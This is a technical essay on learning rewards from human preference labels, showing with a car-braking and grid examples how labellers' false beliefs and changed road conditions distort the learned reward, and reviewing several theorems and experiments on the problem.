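The bootstrapped return adds $V(s_T)$, the labeller's estimate of what the last state in the clip is worth. In reinforcement learning, bootstrapping means completing an unfinished sum with an estimate. The labeller's estimate can reflect false beliefs about the road, the driver or both. The learner fits $V$ to the labels along with the reward, so it doesn't require those beliefs as input.

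### A grid with an imaginary exit

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The labeller wants it to arrive quickly, so each step has a reward of −1 and the treasure has a large positive reward. Clip A shows one step left, to the edge of the grid, and clip B shows two steps towards the treasure. The left edge is a dead end, but some labellers may believe the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

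To put numbers on this, suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, the robot starts in the second, and the treasure in the seventh is worth 10. The bootstrapped returns are then:

| What the labeller believes | Clip A | Clip B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left edge is a dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 12% |
| The grid wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 95% |

Both labellers want the same thing, and under partial return both would prefer A about 73% of the time because it takes one step instead of two.

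Suppose a learner uses the regret-based preference model and the grid's true dynamics, in which the edge is a dead end, and assumes that the labeller knows these dynamics. The mistaken labeller's labels imply that moving left is the best action in the leftmost cell. On the real grid, that action leaves the robot where it was and uses up a step. The learner can fit the labels only by assigning a large reward to walking into the wall, and a robot trained on this reward will keep walking into it.

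If the labeller chooses by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes this, the false belief goes into $V$ instead. The leftmost cell gets a high value because the labeller thinks it is next to the treasure, while the reward for walking into the wall stays at −1. The learner can separate the reward from $V$ by comparing clips that end in the same cell. $V$ then cancels, so any preference between the clips must come from the reward. For example, if a labeller prefers reaching the leftmost cell in one step to reaching it in three, each step must have negative reward, whatever the labeller believes about the edge.

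### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this result, which they call the Alignment Theorem. They assume that some reward function expresses what the person wants from complete, endless futures. They also assume that the person compares two clips by imagining how each would continue, under a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, and choosing the clip with the better complete future. What the person imagines can be quite wrong. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions $R$ and $V$ reproduces all the person's choices between clips, and in any such pair, $R$ ranks complete futures as the person would.

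The proof subtracts the average reward per step in the imagined future from every reward. This average depends on the person's beliefs, but it is the same in every state, so subtracting it does not change the ranking of futures. $V$ includes the other effects of belief.

The average is the same everywhere only if the labeller believes that nothing in a clip permanently affects how the system spends its time. A permanently wrecked car violates this condition. Marklund and Van Roy fix a simpler violation by adding a fictitious state to the model, and the same method works for a wreck if the labeller counts it as a finite loss, like the 50 points at the crossing.

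The researchers also tested the idea on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated labellers who wanted the robot to reach the same corner, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root-mean-square error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. The researchers had deliberately made the task harder by removing all pairs of clips that ended in the same square. Learning was faster when every clip ended in the same square, particularly when the simulated labeller's values varied widely.

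The simulated labellers followed the bootstrapped-return model exactly, and real people may not. Marklund and Van Roy work out what happens when the labeller and the learner use different models. The table shows whether the learner recovers a reward that matches the labeller's goals, given unlimited labels:

| How the labeller chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret-based model | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
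|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret-based | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct | Only if beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

In the middle row, the learner knows the true dynamics. Assuming that labellers choose by bootstrapped return is never worse than the alternatives, but it cannot correct for a labeller who chooses by advantage and has false beliefs. Such a labeller gives the step into the wall the highest possible score because it would be the best move on the grid they imagine, even though the clip shows the robot staying in place. A labeller who chooses by bootstrapped return at least notices that the robot has used up a step and is still in the same cell. The protection against false beliefs therefore depends on whether people pay attention to the outcomes they see, which an experiment with simulated labellers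 cannot establish.

### A braking clip that ends before the skid

Suppose one clip shows a car at the crossing on the wet road and ends just as it starts to brake late, before it has stopped or skidded. The other clip shows early braking. Two labellers who watch both clips want the same things as in the earlier example, but one believes that late braking leads to a skid 0.5% of the time and the other correctly believes 10%. By bootstrapped return, late braking scores 1 for the time saved, minus 50 times the believed probability of a skid.

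| Believed chance of a skid | Score for late braking | Chance of choosing late braking | Skid penalty inferred if the learner assumes both believe 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.68 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1 − 5 = −4 | 0.02 | 50 |

The last column comes from a learner that uses the true figure of 10% and models both labellers as knowing it. To fit the optimistic labeller's choices, the skid penalty $c$ must satisfy $1 - 0.1c = 0.75$, so $c = 2.5$. This implies that the optimistic labeller minds a skid one-twentieth as much as the other. If the learner instead holds the penalty at 50 and fits the value of time, it gets 5.75 instead of 1, and the labeller appears to be in much more of a hurry. In both cases, the learned reward represents a difference in beliefs as a difference in preferences. Someone who knew the true risk and valued a skid at −2.5 would give the same answers as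 the optimistic labeller.

A learner that assumes partial return makes a cruder mistake. Late braking is the only thing it sees in the clip, so it records 0.75 or −4 as the reward for late braking itself. (The learner's own model of the dynamics can be wrong too. For pairwise comparisons, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, separate the reward error that this causes from the error due to having too few labels.)

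Beliefs about the driver work the same way, and the belief-based model describes them directly. Suppose that on a dry road, a car with perfect brake control skids 0.5% of the time after the clip ends, while the car that training will produce skids 3% of the time. A labeller who imagines the perfect car values late braking at 0.75 and chooses it 68% of the time, while one who imagines the trained car values it at −0.5 and chooses it 38% of the time.

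The bootstrapped-return learner has the best theoretical protection, but unfinished clips weaken that protection. The optimistic labeller's choices determine only the sum of reward and value, 0.75, so the reward could be 1 with a value of −0.25, or 0.75 with a value of 0. In clips where both cars come to rest at the line, the values cancel, so adding such clips would let the learner identify the reward of 1 from the remaining preference for late braking.

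The learner can get the skid penalty only from clips that show a skid. If every clip ends before a skid, the labeller's fear of skidding goes into $V$, which the learner discards when it trains the car. The remaining reward includes a bonus for saving time but no penalty for skidding. The well-informed labeller would have been better off with the partial-return learner, which keeps the −4. The Alignment Theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes the learner has the labeller's choices between clips of every kind, including clips with skids.

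### When the expectation is correct

The partial-return learner can learn the wrong reward even if the labeller predicts the future perfectly. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5. The clip of the worse action ends in a state worth 1, and the clip of the better action ends in a state worth −1. Adding the reward to the value of the final state gives scores of 1 and −0.5, so the labeller chooses the worse action about 82% of the time. If pairs like this are common in the dataset, the learner gives the worse action a higher reward. A different selection of clips could reverse the result, so the learned reward depends partly on where the recordings were cut.

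*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves a sharper result for very short clips. Suppose a labeller compares pairs of single transitions that start in the same state. The reward for the starting state cancels, so only the values of the next states affect the choice. A learner that assumes partial return treats these values as rewards. With enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the labeller's value function plus a constant.

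An example with three states shows how much harm a mistaken expectation can do. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it receives no reward and has a small chance at each step of moving to an intermediate state. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step, and the agent can either stay there or move to the goal. The goal gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the common state.

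In their illustration, the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 15 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 20. A full circuit takes 17 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 1.1 per step. Because the intermediate state leads to the goal, its value is about 16.8 higher than that of the common state. If the learner mistakes this value for reward, the agent can get a learned reward of 16.8 per step by staying in the intermediate state, compared with about 2.1 per step for a full circuit. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average any policy can achieve.

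Marklund and colleagues also prove that mixing even a little value into the reward leads to the same outcome if the reward for reaching the goal is large enough and the agent can reach it only rarely. They caution that their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems. Still, the example shows that correcting labellers' beliefs would not be enough if the learner still treats anticipation as reward.

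### A bound on the cost of a false belief

Dandekar and colleagues calculate how much performance a labeller's false belief can cost. They compare the labeller's belief with an ideal belief, meaning one whose labels produce the best policy that any labelling of the same clips could produce. Call that policy $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$, and suppose the labeller's belief differs from the ideal by $\delta$ in the value of one action $a'$ in one state $s'$. The resulting policy $\pi^{\delta}_{\text{post}}$ then satisfies

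$$J(\pi^{\delta}_{\text{post}}) \geq J(\pi^*_{\text{post}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The theorem assumes that each clip contains a single action, that choices are free of noise, and that the policy follows all the labels and stores a separate action for each state.

Under these assumptions, the trained policy takes whichever action the labeller values most in each state. If the labeller overvalues $a'$ by less than its distance from the best action, the ranking stays the same and nothing is lost. If $\delta$ exceeds that distance, the policy switches to $a'$ in state $s'$ and is otherwise unchanged. A standard result called the performance difference lemma then gives the change in return:

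$$J(\pi^{\delta}_{\text{post}}) - J(\pi^*_{\text{post}}) = \frac{d(s')}{1-\gamma}\left[Q^{\pi^*_{\text{post}}}(s',a') - Q^{\pi^*_{\text{post}}}(s',a^*)\right]$$

Here $a^*$ is the action $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$ takes in $s'$, and $d(s')$ is the discounted share of time the new policy spends in $s'$. An error of $\delta$ was enough to move $a'$ past $a^*$, so the two actions were at most $\delta$ apart and the bracket is at least $-\delta$. Since $d(s')$ cannot exceed 1, the bound follows.

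The last step depends on an unstated condition. An error of $\delta$ closes the distance between the two actions under the ideal belief, but the bracket measures the distance under the value function of $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$. The proof works if the ideal belief matches that value function. Dandekar and colleagues describe the ideal belief as accurate, which suggests that it does, but they define it by the policy it leads to and say that it is "not derived from" that policy.

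The wet crossing shows why this matters. We treat it as a single decision, so $\gamma = 0$. Late braking is worth −4, the optimistic labeller values it at 0.75, and the resulting policy loses 4. If the ideal belief is the true value, $\delta$ is 4.75 and the bound holds. But a belief that valued late braking at −0.01 would also make the car brake early, so it would qualify as ideal if only the resulting policy mattered. The optimistic labeller's value differs from that belief by 0.76, so the bound would be 0.76, which is less than the actual loss of 4.

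Dandekar and colleagues extend the theorem to several errors by replacing $\delta$ with the largest one. This works for errors in different states, because the shares of time spent in those states add up to no more than 1. It appears to fail when a labeller misvalues two actions in the same state in opposite directions. Suppose a labeller thinks the chance of a skid on the wet road is 5.8%, and so values late braking at −1.9 instead of −4. The labeller also worries that a car that brakes early will be hit from behind, and so values early braking at −2.1 instead of 0. Each error is 2.1, and neither would change the choice by itself. Together they put late braking ahead, which lowers the value obtained by 4, nearly twice the 2.1 that the extended bound allows. The sum of the two errors, 4.2, is a valid limit, so a safe general version would replace $\delta$ with twice the largest error.

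A more detailed version in the appendix multiplies each error by the share of time the policy spends in that error's state. It covers only errors that each change the action in their own state, so it does not apply to this example either. It still suggests that a false belief about a junction does little harm if the car hardly ever goes there, but can do a lot if the junction is on its daily route.

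The bound is loose even when it holds. With a discount factor of 0.99, it allows a loss of up to 100 for an error of 1 in the labeller's values. The theorem also does not cover neural networks, in which a wrong label for one state can change behaviour in others.

### What the simulated labels show

Dandekar and colleagues therefore ran an experiment without most of these restrictions. An agent crosses a grid of 7 by 7 cells to reach a goal worth 200, and two cells on the direct route are cliffs worth −200. The agent cannot act perfectly: with a fixed probability, it takes a random action instead of the one it has learned. Simulated labellers compared 100 random journeys using the belief-based model, each assuming a particular noise level. The researchers then trained the agent with an algorithm that learns a policy directly from the comparisons. The table gives the average returns over 20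 runs:

| Noise the labeller assumes | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The best result in each column is in bold. When the agent is very noisy, a labeller who assumes perfect control encourages it to walk beside the cliffs, and it often falls off. A belief that matches the agent's actual noise level gives the best return at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, although at 0.3 its lead over the assumption of perfect control is small and the 95% intervals overlap.

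At an actual noise level of 0.1, the labeller who assumes a perfect agent gets a much higher return than the one who assumes the correct noise, 3.11 against 1.47. The intervals are far apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The accurate belief, 0.1, cannot be the ideal belief, since another belief leads to a better policy. The proof of the bound requires the accurate and ideal beliefs to be the same, which is not the case here.

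A belief closer to the truth does not always help either. When the actual noise is 0.5, a labeller who assumes 0.1 does worse than one who assumes no noise. The experiment supports the claim that misjudging a weak agent can be harmful, but a developer could not use the size of the misjudgement to predict the harm.

### How sensitive is the reward to a wrong model of people?

No model of how people judge or act will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a useless one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan study this question for demonstrations instead of comparisons in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their learner observes people's actions and assumes that people tend to choose the highest-value actions, with some randomness.

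Hong and colleagues give a worst-case result for actions recorded on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. For any set of such actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest possible between any two candidate rewards. They construct this person by sharply raising the probability of actions within tiny intervals around the recorded ones, but only under the person's true reward. The intervals contain all the learner's data, but are so narrow that overall behaviour hardly changes. Real misconceptions are unlikely to match a dataset so closely. Somebody who overestimates grip will misjudge a whole range of braking points, including many that nobody recorded.

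The reassuring result needs two assumptions. The data must point to a single best reward, and the probability of each action must be strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters. This means that the logarithm of the probability, plotted against a parameter, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Once an action starts to become less likely as a parameter rises, it therefore cannot become more likely again. Hong and colleagues show that this can fail even on a 3 by 3 grid, where moving up is best when the parameter is low or high but not in between.

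If both assumptions hold, then on average

$$\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \leq \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true reward parameters, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the person's actual behaviour differs from the assumed behaviour. With plenty of data, the reasoning is fairly simple. The inferred reward fits the data at least as well as the true one. Strong log-concavity makes the fit worsen quickly with distance from the inferred reward, so the true reward can be far away only if it fits badly under the assumed model. How badly it can fit is limited by $D$.

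Hong and colleagues also show that false beliefs about the dynamics increase $D$ at most in proportion to the error in the believed probabilities. The multiplier is $2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Their gridworlds have five actions, a discount factor of 0.98 and a reward of 3 at the goal, so the multiplier is at least 75,000. Even an error of one percentage point in a believed probability makes the bound too loose to be useful.

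The experiments are more encouraging. In three grids of 8 by 4 cells, the agent had a 30% chance of moving in a direction other than the one it chose. Simulated demonstrators underestimated this chance. The more they underestimated it, the more often they headed past lava traps towards a distant goal worth 3, even when a waypoint worth 1 was nearby and safe to reach. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily as behaviour moved away from the assumed model. As the false belief strengthened, the error grew fastest in the grid where that belief changed behaviour most.

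The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people supplied demonstrations, and they tended to crash before moving far enough sideways because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the researchers brought the learner's assumed model closer to this behaviour, the learner inferred the pad's position more accurately.

The error is also proportionate for the optimistic labeller at the crossing. A learner that assumes everyone knows the true risk of 10% infers a skid penalty of 500 times the labeller's believed risk, so halving the error in the belief halves the error in the penalty. But the car's behaviour on the wet road switches abruptly from early to late braking when the believed risk falls below the 2% break-even point, where the inferred penalty is 10. Hong and colleagues bound only the error in the reward because of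 a related problem. Without knowing where a system will use the reward, they cannot rule out dynamics that turn a small error into a large loss.

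## How the error carries over to a new condition

A reward model that works on dry roads can fail in the rain for three reasons. It may have learned a value for late braking that reflects the low skid risk of a dry road, and keep applying that value in the wet. It may also have learned the wrong one of two rewards that fit the dry-road labels equally well but differ on wet roads. These two failures can happen even if every label is correct. Finally, labellers may rate wet-road clips while still picturing a dry road, which makes the labels wrong.

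### A dry-road score on a wet road

A learner that assumes partial return treats the dry-road values of late and early braking, +0.75 and 0, as rewards for the actions themselves. On a dry road, the car then correctly brakes late. On a wet road, the learned reward for braking late is still +0.75, so the car brakes late again and loses 4 per approach compared with braking early. A reward model that takes water on the road as an input could respond to it, but labels from dry roads provide no information about how it should.

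If 10% of approaches are wet, this car averages 0.275 per approach, and a car that always chose correctly would average 0.675, so the average loss is 0.4. The car still chooses correctly 90% of the time, so a test that counts correct choices would make it look quite good. It skids about 14.5 times in 1,000 approaches, and ten of those skids happen in the 100 wet approaches.

The mistake is hard to notice while the road stays the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study labellers who choose by the optimal advantage $A^*$ and a learner that treats it as a reward. Since $A^*$ is never above 0, an agent that collects it as reward can get at most 0 from any state, and it gets 0 by always taking the best action. Every state then has a value of 0, so

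$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \times 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

The agent learns the same policy it would have learned from the true reward. In simulations it also learned faster, because the score immediately indicates which action is best.

In this proof, the transition probabilities are multiplied by zero, so they drop out. The policy that was best on the dry road therefore stays best under the learned reward for any transition probabilities, including those for a wet or icy road. Knox and colleagues prove the theorem for a fixed condition, where it is reassuring. But for a car that moves from dry roads to wet ones, the same algebra means that no amount of further training on this reward will teach it to brake early.

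A fitted advantage is approximate, so the best action in a state may score slightly above or below 0. Knox and colleagues found in small grid worlds that such errors can make an agent avoid or seek the end of an episode. For example, an agent that can collect a positive total by returning to the same state has a reason to circle forever. When the researchers shifted the scores so that the best action always got 0, the effect disappeared. These tests kept the dynamics fixed. In a new condition, fitting errors could change the car's behaviour, but nothing would make it the change that the new road requires.

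Language models may have the same problem. Engineers often train a chatbot as if each reply ended the conversation, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. Knox and colleagues argue that the learned score is better interpreted as an advantage, which already includes the value of what comes next. Suppose labellers approve of a reply containing a risky computer command because they expect the user to read it before running it. The same score would be dangerous in a system that runs commands automatically.

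### Why shaping survives a change of road

Some changes to a reward are harmless on every road, and comparing them with the advantage shows where the advantage goes wrong. Let the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the current state and action. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add this bonus to every step:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

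Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that this bonus, known as potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is that the bonuses cancel along any journey $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. (If the journey ends, the final state must have a potential of 0.) The dynamics affect which states the car passes through, but every journey from $s_0$ receives the same total bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The bonus therefore doesn't change the ranking of policies, whatever the dynamics are.

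The advantage looks almost identical to a shaped reward:

$$A^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')] - V(s)$$

This is shaping with $\Phi = V$, except that it averages over the next states with the old probabilities. In a new condition, the advantage differs from the average of the shaped reward by

$$\sum_{s'} [P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a) - P_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a)]\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')]$$

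Unlike the shaping bonus, this error depends on the action, so it can change which action comes out ahead.

Each state at the crossing has its dry-road value as its potential, which is 0.75 for approaching, 0 for having stopped and −50 for having started to skid. Without discounting, the shaped reward for late braking is 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 if the car stops safely and 1 − 50 − 0.75 = −49.75 if it skids. The shaped reward for early braking is −0.75. Shaping applies the skid penalty as soon as the skid starts, so no further penalty follows. The table gives the average total for each choice.

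| Reward in use | Late, dry | Early, dry | Late, wet | Early, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.75 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | −0.75 | −4.75 | −0.75 |
| Dry advantage used as reward | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |

Shaping lowers every entry by 0.75, so it does not change which action is chosen. The dry advantage matches the shaped reward on the dry road, but on the wet road it is 4.75 too high for late braking, the same amount the error formula gives.

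Multiplying a reward by a positive number is also harmless. Ng and colleagues prove that any other change may lead to a worse policy unless more is known about the task. Many other changes are harmless on a single known road, so training only on that road doesn't teach a learner to avoid them.

Shaping cancels out only if the agent uses the same discount factor as the shaping. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent can go straight to its destination or detour through a middle state. If the middle state has potential $X$ and the shaping uses discount factor $\gamma_1$, the agent receives a bonus of $\gamma_1 X$ for entering that state and a penalty of $X$ for leaving it. An agent that discounts by $\gamma_2$ therefore gains $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)X$ from the detour. With $X = 100$, $\gamma_1 = 0.99$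 and $\gamma_2 = 0.95$, the gain is 4, as much as the car loses by braking late in the wet.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The error comes from attaching the value of a consequence to an action, so one remedy is to use a reward that doesn't depend on actions. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) define a reward as disentangled for a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics in the set. They call the advantage heavily entangled because its value for each action depends on what the optimal policy would do in the training condition.

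Their method learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons. One network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to fool it. The network's score has the form

$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

so $h$ can take up any shaping, and engineers keep only $g$ for the new condition. In simulated tests, rewards of this kind carried over to an altered maze and a partly disabled robot, where rewards on actions did not.

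Fu and colleagues also prove that a state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics, provided that the true reward depends only on the state and the learned one yields the optimal policy in training. It must also be possible to link all the states in a chain, with each neighbouring pair reachable in one step from some common state. In the proof, the learned and true rewards differ by a shaping term with some potential $f$. Neither reward depends on the action, so every action in a state must lead to the same average $f$. Fu and colleagues conclude that $f$ is equal in all the next states and hence constant. That follows if each action has one certain result, but when results are random, different values of $f$ can have the same average. So the theorem appears to need deterministic dynamics or some further condition, and we can't assume that a braking car meets either requirement.

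A second theorem states the converse, that a reward can be disentangled for all dynamics only if it is state-only. Potential-based shaping is a counterexample, because it depends on the next state but remains disentangled under all dynamics. But the claim holds for rewards that depend on just the current state and action. This is because, under dynamics where the action doesn't affect what follows, the true reward treats all actions as equal, so a disentangled reward must too.

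Leaving actions out of the reward can also lower performance when conditions stay the same. On the Half-Cheetah benchmark, the unrestricted version of the method scored about 1,840 and the state-only version 892, although the two were much closer on three other tasks. Passengers care about harsh braking itself, so a state-only reward for a car would need a state that records how hard the car is braking.

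### Two rewards that agree on a dry road

Suppose a learner does score outcomes, with a reward of $x$ when late braking ends in a safe stop and $y$ when it ends in a skid. The labellers know the dry road, but every clip stops before the outcome, so their choices depend only on the average. All the labels can reveal is that $0.995x + 0.005y = 0.75$. Many pairs satisfy this equation:

| Reward for a safe stop | Reward for a skid | Late braking, dry | Late braking, wet |
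|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −49 | 0.75 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.75 | 5.5 |

The first row is the true reward. The second ignores skids and the third rewards them heavily, but no number of these labels could rule out either one, even if every label were accurate. A car trained on the third reward would behave perfectly on dry roads but brake late on wet ones to make itself skid.

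Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that the error can carry over wherever the dynamics change. They call a reward partially identifiable if several candidates fit even unlimited data. Moving reward between the possible next states of an action, while keeping its average the same under the old dynamics, doesn't change the value of any policy in the old condition. Data that depends only on those values, as demonstrations do under most models, therefore cannot reveal the move.

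Rewards for the next states can be chosen to give an action any value in the new condition. They must satisfy two linear equations, one setting their average under the old probabilities and the other setting their average under the new ones. A solution always exists because the two lists of probabilities differ and each adds up to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other. The same construction works separately for every action whose consequences have changed.

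In his later thesis, Skalse measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, the maximum. He shows that if the dynamics differ even slightly for a single action, two rewards that look the same in training can be at a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new condition. In one of his examples, two rewards both favour moving right when the agent is on a slippery grid. On firm ground, one still favours moving right, but the other favours moving left.

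A very small change in the skid probability can reverse the choice only if the rewards differ greatly. If the probability changes by $\Delta p$, the value of late braking changes by $\Delta p\,(y - x)$. Going from 0.5% to 0.6% could turn +0.75 into −4 only if a skid were 4,750 points worse than a safe stop. If every reward is known to lie between −50 and 50, that change can shift the value by at most 0.1. The distance that Skalse uses ignores the overall scale of a reward, so it doesn't reflect this bound. From dry to wet, the probability changes by 9.5 percentage points, so the same reward range allows a shift of up to 9.5, which is more than enough to reverse the choice.

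The theorem also shows only that a bad reward exists, and a learner might not choose it. A network usually tends towards some fits over others, perhaps towards those that treat skids and safe stops alike. Skalse and colleagues point out that if two conditions have very different reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on these tendencies. Engineers might still get a good reward, but it would be by luck rather than because of the labels.

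Clips that show the outcome are more informative. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition possible in the old condition, provided that labellers choose by the summed reward in each clip, follow Bradley-Terry exactly and compare clips of every length. If labellers compare only whole journeys from the start, the rewards of transitions the car can never reach remain undetermined. Some shaping also remains undetermined, but this is harmless.

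An event that is possible on a dry road may still be missing from a real dataset. A set of 200 dry clips of late braking has a 37% chance of containing no skids. Some wet-road events, such as a car floating on a film of water with no steering, may never occur on a dry road, and dry-road labels don't determine the reward for them.

### Dry-road expectations in wet-road labels

Collecting labels on wet roads would settle these questions if labellers judged wet roads correctly. But if they still expect the dry skid rate of 0.5%, a learner that assumes partial return gives late braking a score of +0.75 on wet roads too, and the car again loses 4 per approach. A check for missing wet-road data would not detect this error, because the labels were collected on wet roads.

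A more sophisticated learner can spread the labellers' mistake to new conditions. As the previous section showed, a learner that is given the true wet skid rate and assumes the labellers know it too infers a skid penalty of 2.5 instead of 50. On an icy road where late braking leads to a skid 30% of the time, the learned value of late braking is 1 − 0.3 × 2.5 = +0.25, and the true value is 1 − 0.3 × 50 = −14. The car would brake late whenever the skid probability was below 40%. The labellers' mistake about rain lowers the learned penalty for skids in every condition, including ice, which they might well have judged correctly.

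Skalse considers a learner that infers a reward from behaviour while assuming slightly wrong dynamics. He proves that, for the standard models of how people act, even a small error in the assumed dynamics can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policy. Labellers who picture a dry road while the learner assumes a wet one create this kind of mismatch, although his theorems concern demonstrated policies, not choices between clips.

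This is consistent with the more reassuring bound of Hong and colleagues, because their assumptions rule out other reward functions that fit the data equally well, whereas Skalse allows every reward function, including ones that reward skids. If engineers already know that the reward is a bonus of 1 for time and an unknown penalty for skids, Hong and colleagues' bound is the better guide.

It is unclear how often labellers carry expectations across in this way. The simulator studies of winter driving suggest it happens, but labellers may differ from drivers. Labellers could also adjust too much, particularly if the rain looks dramatic on camera.

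### Dangerous errors and expensive ones

A labeller can also make the opposite mistake and believe that late braking on a dry road carries a 10% chance of skidding. This labeller values late braking at −4 and teaches the car to brake early. The car never skids at this crossing, but it loses 0.75 on every dry approach. It loses nothing on wet approaches, where early braking is correct anyway. If the learner interprets the −4 as though the labeller knew the true dry skid rate of 0.5%, it infers a skid penalty of 1,000. A car trained with that penalty brakes early wherever the chance of a skid exceeds 0.1%.

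This error causes fewer skids, but its average loss is higher when only 10% of approaches are wet. Constant early braking then loses 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 per approach, compared with 0.4 for constant late braking. The average losses are equal when about 16% of approaches are wet. The penalty of 50 already accounts for the harm of a skid, so in a dry climate, someone who is sure of that number should prefer the late-braking car.

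Few people could be that sure. If the true penalty is 100, late braking is worth +0.5 in the dry and −9 in the wet. The bold car then loses 0.9 per approach and the cautious one 0.45, so their ranking reverses. The designer of a real car would also ask who bears the loss. Passengers in the cautious car arrive a little later, while a skid at a crossing may injure a pedestrian who gained nothing from the time saved.

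The cautious error is also easier to find, because it makes the car slow on every dry approach and passengers will complain. Late braking in the wet usually ends with a prompt stop that looks skilful, so it is harder to notice.

A false expectation does no harm in a new condition if the right action still ranks highest. If a wrong action ranks highest, the error is minor when the worst that action can do is waste time, and dangerous when it can cause severe or irreversible damage. How serious the error is depends on the situation on the road as well as the labeller's temperament. With a lorry close behind, sudden early braking may be dangerous, and a labeller with an exaggerated fear of skidding would then teach the car to brake in a way that causes a collision.

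### Scoring outcomes instead of actions

A reward on outcomes, with +1 for the time saved and −50 for a skid, lets the car work out that braking late is better in the dry and braking early is better in the wet, without any new labels. A score of +0.75 for late braking cannot produce both behaviours, because it already includes the skid penalty multiplied by the dry skid rate.

The car now needs a correct estimate of the skid rate on the new road. If its planner, or the simulator that trains it, uses the dry figure of 0.5% in the rain, the car will brake late and lose 4 per approach even though the reward is perfect. The engineers' model can therefore reintroduce false expectations about the road. But engineers can measure tyre grip and correct their model without consulting labellers, whereas a skid rate built into a reward is hard to find and even harder to replace.

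The labels must also give each outcome the right weight, which is difficult when one outcome is terrible. Skalse and colleagues note that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes. Everyone ranks a late, safe stop above an early stop, and an early stop above a skid, whether the skid penalty is 10 or 50. Under Bradley-Terry, the rate of wrong answers shows the size of the gap, but a labeller would choose a skid over an early stop only once in about 8,100 comparisons if the penalty were 10, and practically never if it were 50. A thousand labels would probably look the same either way. Yet on a damp road with a 5% skid rate, late braking is better if the penalty is 10, and early braking is better if it is 50.

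Asking labellers to choose between risks measures the weight more efficiently. A labeller who is indifferent between braking early and braking late with a 2% chance of skidding has a skid penalty of 50. This works only if the labeller believes the 2% figure, so the measurement again depends on their expectation.

The car brakes late whenever its estimated skid rate multiplied by the learned penalty is less than 1, so errors in the two numbers compound. On the wet road, the correct product is 0.10 × 50 = 5, five times the threshold. If the estimated rate is 0.04 and the learned penalty is 20, each too low by a factor of 2.5, the product is 0.8 and the car brakes late.

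## Testing a learned reward under changed conditions

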